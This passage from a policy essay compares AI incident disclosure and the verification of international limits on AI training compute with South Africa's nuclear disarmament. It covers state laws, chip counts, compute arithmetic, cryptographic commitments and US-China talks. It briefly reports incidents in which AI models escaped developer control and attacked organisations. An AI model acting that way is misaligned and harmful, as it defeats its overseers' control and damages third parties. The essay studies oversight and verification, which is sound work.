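That pressure works only on a developer that has looked for incidents. One that never searches its test records can truthfully say that it knows of none, and outsiders can't tell whether its tests were safe or its staff just didn't check. The new laws leave developers some room not to look. New York and Illinois require regular confidential summaries of any assessment a developer makes of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty applies only if a company has made an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the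 company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

Unlike South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons, AI developers still use the information they keep secret. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts of its models' reasoning, and a detailed account of a break-in can help someone attempt another. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts for a different reason, to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Readers can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding information for reasons like these or to avoid embarrassment.

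New York and Illinois handle redactions quite well in the documents that developers have to publish. A developer that redacts a passage must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. But this rule doesn't cover incident reports that developers publish voluntarily.

Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, as the Daily Herald reports, and OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI made that request a month after learning of the breach. If a rule binds every large developer, the open ones are no longer the only ones to face added scrutiny. Such a rule is also easier to follow for a company that already has the staff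 to comply, so support for regulation is only modest evidence of good intentions.

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. The framework would be most useful if it set a fixed threshold and deadline for reporting incidents in which a model escapes control but does no measurable damage. OpenAI can now decide whether to announce such an incident after seeing how bad it looks. With a published rule, outsiders who discovered an unreported case could show that the company had broken its commitment.

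## What states could show about their AI development

No international agreement limits how many computing operations may be used to train an AI model, but researchers have started to work out how a government could show that everyone in its country was keeping to such a limit. The government would have to prove that its declared training was no larger than it said, and that no other large training had taken place. South Africa faced similar questions about whether its list of uranium was correct and complete.

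*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is one of the most detailed studies. They adapted a framework the IAEA uses, interviewed 18 experts, and drew on earlier work by Baker (2023) and by Shavit (2023), who asked which rules on large training runs governments could enforce. They divide the task into four checks, and a government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever was weakest. Inspectors must confirm that each declared model came from the training described and has the properties the rules require. They must also account for all the work done in known data centres, and make sure that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

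A limit on computing operations is only a rough guide to danger. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that better algorithms may quickly let developers build much more capable models with the same amount of computing. A limit that was safe one year could be too loose the next, even if everyone obeyed it.

### What a government could open

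A government could start with a list of the advanced AI chips in the country. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Inspectors could count the chips in a sample of racks and compare the list with the manufacturers' sales records. This check would be less reliable for a country that makes its own chips, as China is trying to do, because the same government might influence both sets of records. A domestic list would also miss chips that the country's companies rent abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

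Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so a government that published their locations and power use would partly confirm what satellites could already see. But Baker and colleagues warn that finding a data centre is far from knowing how its owner uses it. A power meter can show that the chips are busy, but it can't easily show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

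Training records would help with this. They include the code, the data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. They are also the most sensitive material a state could show, since anyone who stole the last checkpoint would have the finished model.

Interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, their value depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. A government would also have to protect whistleblowers from itself. Harack and colleagues think these measures could start fairly quickly but are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

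Invited visits could also begin soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as feasible now, though they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. A hall full of chips looks much the same whatever the chips are computing, so inspectors who saw only the hall would be in the same position as those who saw the shed at Vastrap in 1992.

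| What a government could open | What it would help to show | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most computing the declared chips could do | Chips off the list or rented abroad |
| Data-centre locations and power use | Where the chips are and roughly how busy they are | What they were computing |
| Training records | How developers made each declared model | Training for which nobody handed over records |
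| Staff interviews | Contradictions, and sites or projects left off the list | Whether well-prepared witnesses are lying |
| Invited visits | That declared chips and buildings exist | What happens between visits and at other sites |

Both research teams therefore want equipment that monitors the chips all the time. Security features inside a chip could log its work, or separate devices could record the data passing between chips and how much power the chips use. Harack and colleagues expect new chip features to take several years and perhaps require cooperation from Nvidia and Huawei, while external devices might take only months of concentrated work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect a determined government could bypass either kind until researchers solve a list of open problems. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing,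 but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

### A computing balance

Inspectors could check a declared total in much the same way as the IAEA checked South Africa's uranium-235 balance. The amount of computing a group of chips does is

operations = number of chips × top speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips have to wait for data and for one another.

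As an illustration, take 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, they do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Inspectors can count the chips, look up their top speed and time the run, but utilisation is harder to verify. If the true figure were 45 per cent, five percentage points above the declared one, the chips would have done 3.9 × 10²⁵ more operations than declared. That is nearly twice the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An error of this size at one site could therefore hide a training run larger than GPT-4's.

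A state could not use a single site to hide a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold New York and Illinois use to define a frontier model, because the chips would have to run at about 53 per cent instead of 40. Across ten such sites, however, the possible error would be 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations if inspectors made the same mistake everywhere, and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out. Either amount is enough for a frontier model, though a developer would have to spread the training over several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency.

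Hidden chips would be a simpler way to cheat. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 32,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and about 8,000 could do it in a year. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, those 8,000 would need 12 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. A government could hide 8,000 chips more easily than the largest data centres. It could also do some of the work on hidden chips and the rest within the margin of error at declared sites. Baker and colleagues concede that looking for the single weakest check would miss such a combination.

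### Why uranium is easier to account for

In some ways computing is easier to measure than uranium. Chips can be counted individually, and the error in the example is about an eighth of the total, whereas South Africa's tails were so poorly measured that the uncertainty in its weapons HEU was about 70 per cent.

South Africa's enrichment tails were still in their cylinders years later, and uranium remained in old filters and machinery, so inspectors could go back and measure both again. A metal fragment from Potchefstroom still carried traces of highly enriched uranium long after the tests there. An AI training run leaves no similar physical evidence. When it ends, the chips start another job and the electricity has turned into heat. If the developer deletes its records, inspectors have very little left to measure.

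A finished model can also be copied, so a developer that deletes one in front of inspectors may have another copy elsewhere. Armscor, by contrast, no longer had a bomb core once it had returned it to the AEC. A limit on training is easier to verify than a ban on possessing a model, because training needs thousands of chips for months and keeping a copy needs only storage.

Undeclared sites remain the hardest problem, as they were for the IAEA before 1991. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all data entering and leaving a group of chips, but it treats undeclared chips as out of scope. Harack and colleagues would rely mainly on satellites and spies to discourage governments from leaving sites off their lists. That might work between the United States and China, which both have large intelligence services, but smaller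 countries would have to trust what those services chose to tell them.

### What records kept now could prove later

South Africa could prove as much as it did because the enrichment plant's operating logs happened to survive. A government can avoid depending on such luck by telling its AI developers to keep their training records now, before any agreement exists. The records would not have to be shown to anyone.

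Inspectors could learn little from the records if a developer could rewrite them later. Harack and colleagues describe a safeguard called a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs a file through a public formula that turns it into a short string of characters. Changing anything in the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string. The developer gives the string to an outsider on the day it makes the record. If the developer hands over the file five years later, inspectors apply the formula again, and a matching string proves that nobody has altered the file since.

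Laboratories dated the paper and ink of South Africa's logs to check when they were written. Inspectors could date AI training records more precisely, but in both cases the records could have been false when they were made. Inspectors could also test whether the contents of training records are true, by taking one checkpoint, rerunning the next stretch of training and seeing whether they arrive at the next checkpoint.

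They would not need to rerun much. Suppose a developer divides its run into 10,000 stretches, and an eighth of the records are false because the chips were really training another model. If inspectors rerun n stretches chosen at random, their chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (7/8)ⁿ.

With 23 stretches, the chance is about 95 per cent, and the test uses less than a quarter of one per cent of the original computing. In practice, the test would be less clear-cut. Chips don't always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to allow small differences. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to fool such a test.

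Rerunning also can't reveal work for which the developer handed over no records. If the chips ran at 45 per cent and the developer declared 40, every record it showed could be genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore combine reruns, which make it risky to invent records, with a computing balance, which limits how much work can go unrecorded.

A government that keeps records risks having them stolen, and if it is known to have them, it can't later claim that it has nothing to show. An honest government might accept these drawbacks because it could use the records to answer suspicions about its past that it otherwise couldn't. But commitments can't be backdated, so a government that starts collecting them in 2027 will have much weaker evidence about what its developers trained in 2026.

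### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government appears to have publicly offered foreign inspectors access to its AI data centres or training records. The closest the leading AI powers came was an agreement to talk and warn each other of accidents.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which have almost the same wording, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue that month, and the governments scheduled another for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, *中美人工智慧對話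 登場* (聯合新聞網).

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The exchange would help with any future limit, since inspectors need agreed tests, but sharing a testing method does not show which models a country has trained.

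The incident channel also depends on better domestic reporting. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree which incidents to pass on. The Hugging Face breach showed that American state laws don't cover some serious incidents. On 3 December the White House and six companies set dates for carrying out a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. These audits could help the American government understand what its companies are doing, but China would have little reason to trust an auditor that an American company had chosen and paid.

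Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. It would be very hard to monitor in any case. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI in weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work, because armed forces will not let rivals examine their weapons.

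In September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, but the United States did not join them, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026).

### The case that rivalry rules it out

Governments that see AI as a race have a reason not to let rivals inspect their AI development. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". A leading country would risk revealing how it got ahead, and a trailing country might suspect that any limit on development was meant to keep it behind.

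The first official AI talks between the two countries went badly for that reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese side treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

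A government could start small, by letting inspectors count the chips at one civilian data centre or by opening the records of a model that its rivals have already overtaken. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on a delay between an activity and its inspection, so that any secrets exposed would have lost some of their value. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, which would make later visits less risky. A small display would prove little about the rest of the country, and a government could choose a site where it had little to hide. The display would mainly give both sides practice and show whether inspectors could work without leaks.

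Governments can also choose a limit that needs less intrusion. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union differed mainly over how many on-site inspections to allow each year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer they banned every kind of test except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on only the very largest training runs, which need sites too big to hide.

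The most ambitious reply is that inspectors may not need to see the secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together. A developer would send its encrypted records there, and the computers would check them against the earlier commitments and run the agreed tests. The other side would learn only whether the developer had passed. Some leading chips already have security features that could support such a system. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents such tools as a way to make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

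This proposal addresses the fear of theft fairly well, provided both sides can confirm that nobody has tampered with the equipment. It is less useful for undeclared sites, because a government would send the neutral data centre only the records it chose to declare. It also can't help if a government opposes the limit itself. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit Trump told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but according to VOA he has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

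Attitudes can change quickly, though. In May 2026 an American policy expert told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, and four months later the two governments had agreed to hold them. The newspaper attributes the change to alarm over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis also led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. If a serious AI accident had the same effect in the next year or two, the monitoring equipment would probably not be ready. Governments could then offer chip counts, visits, interviews and whatever training records their developers had kept.
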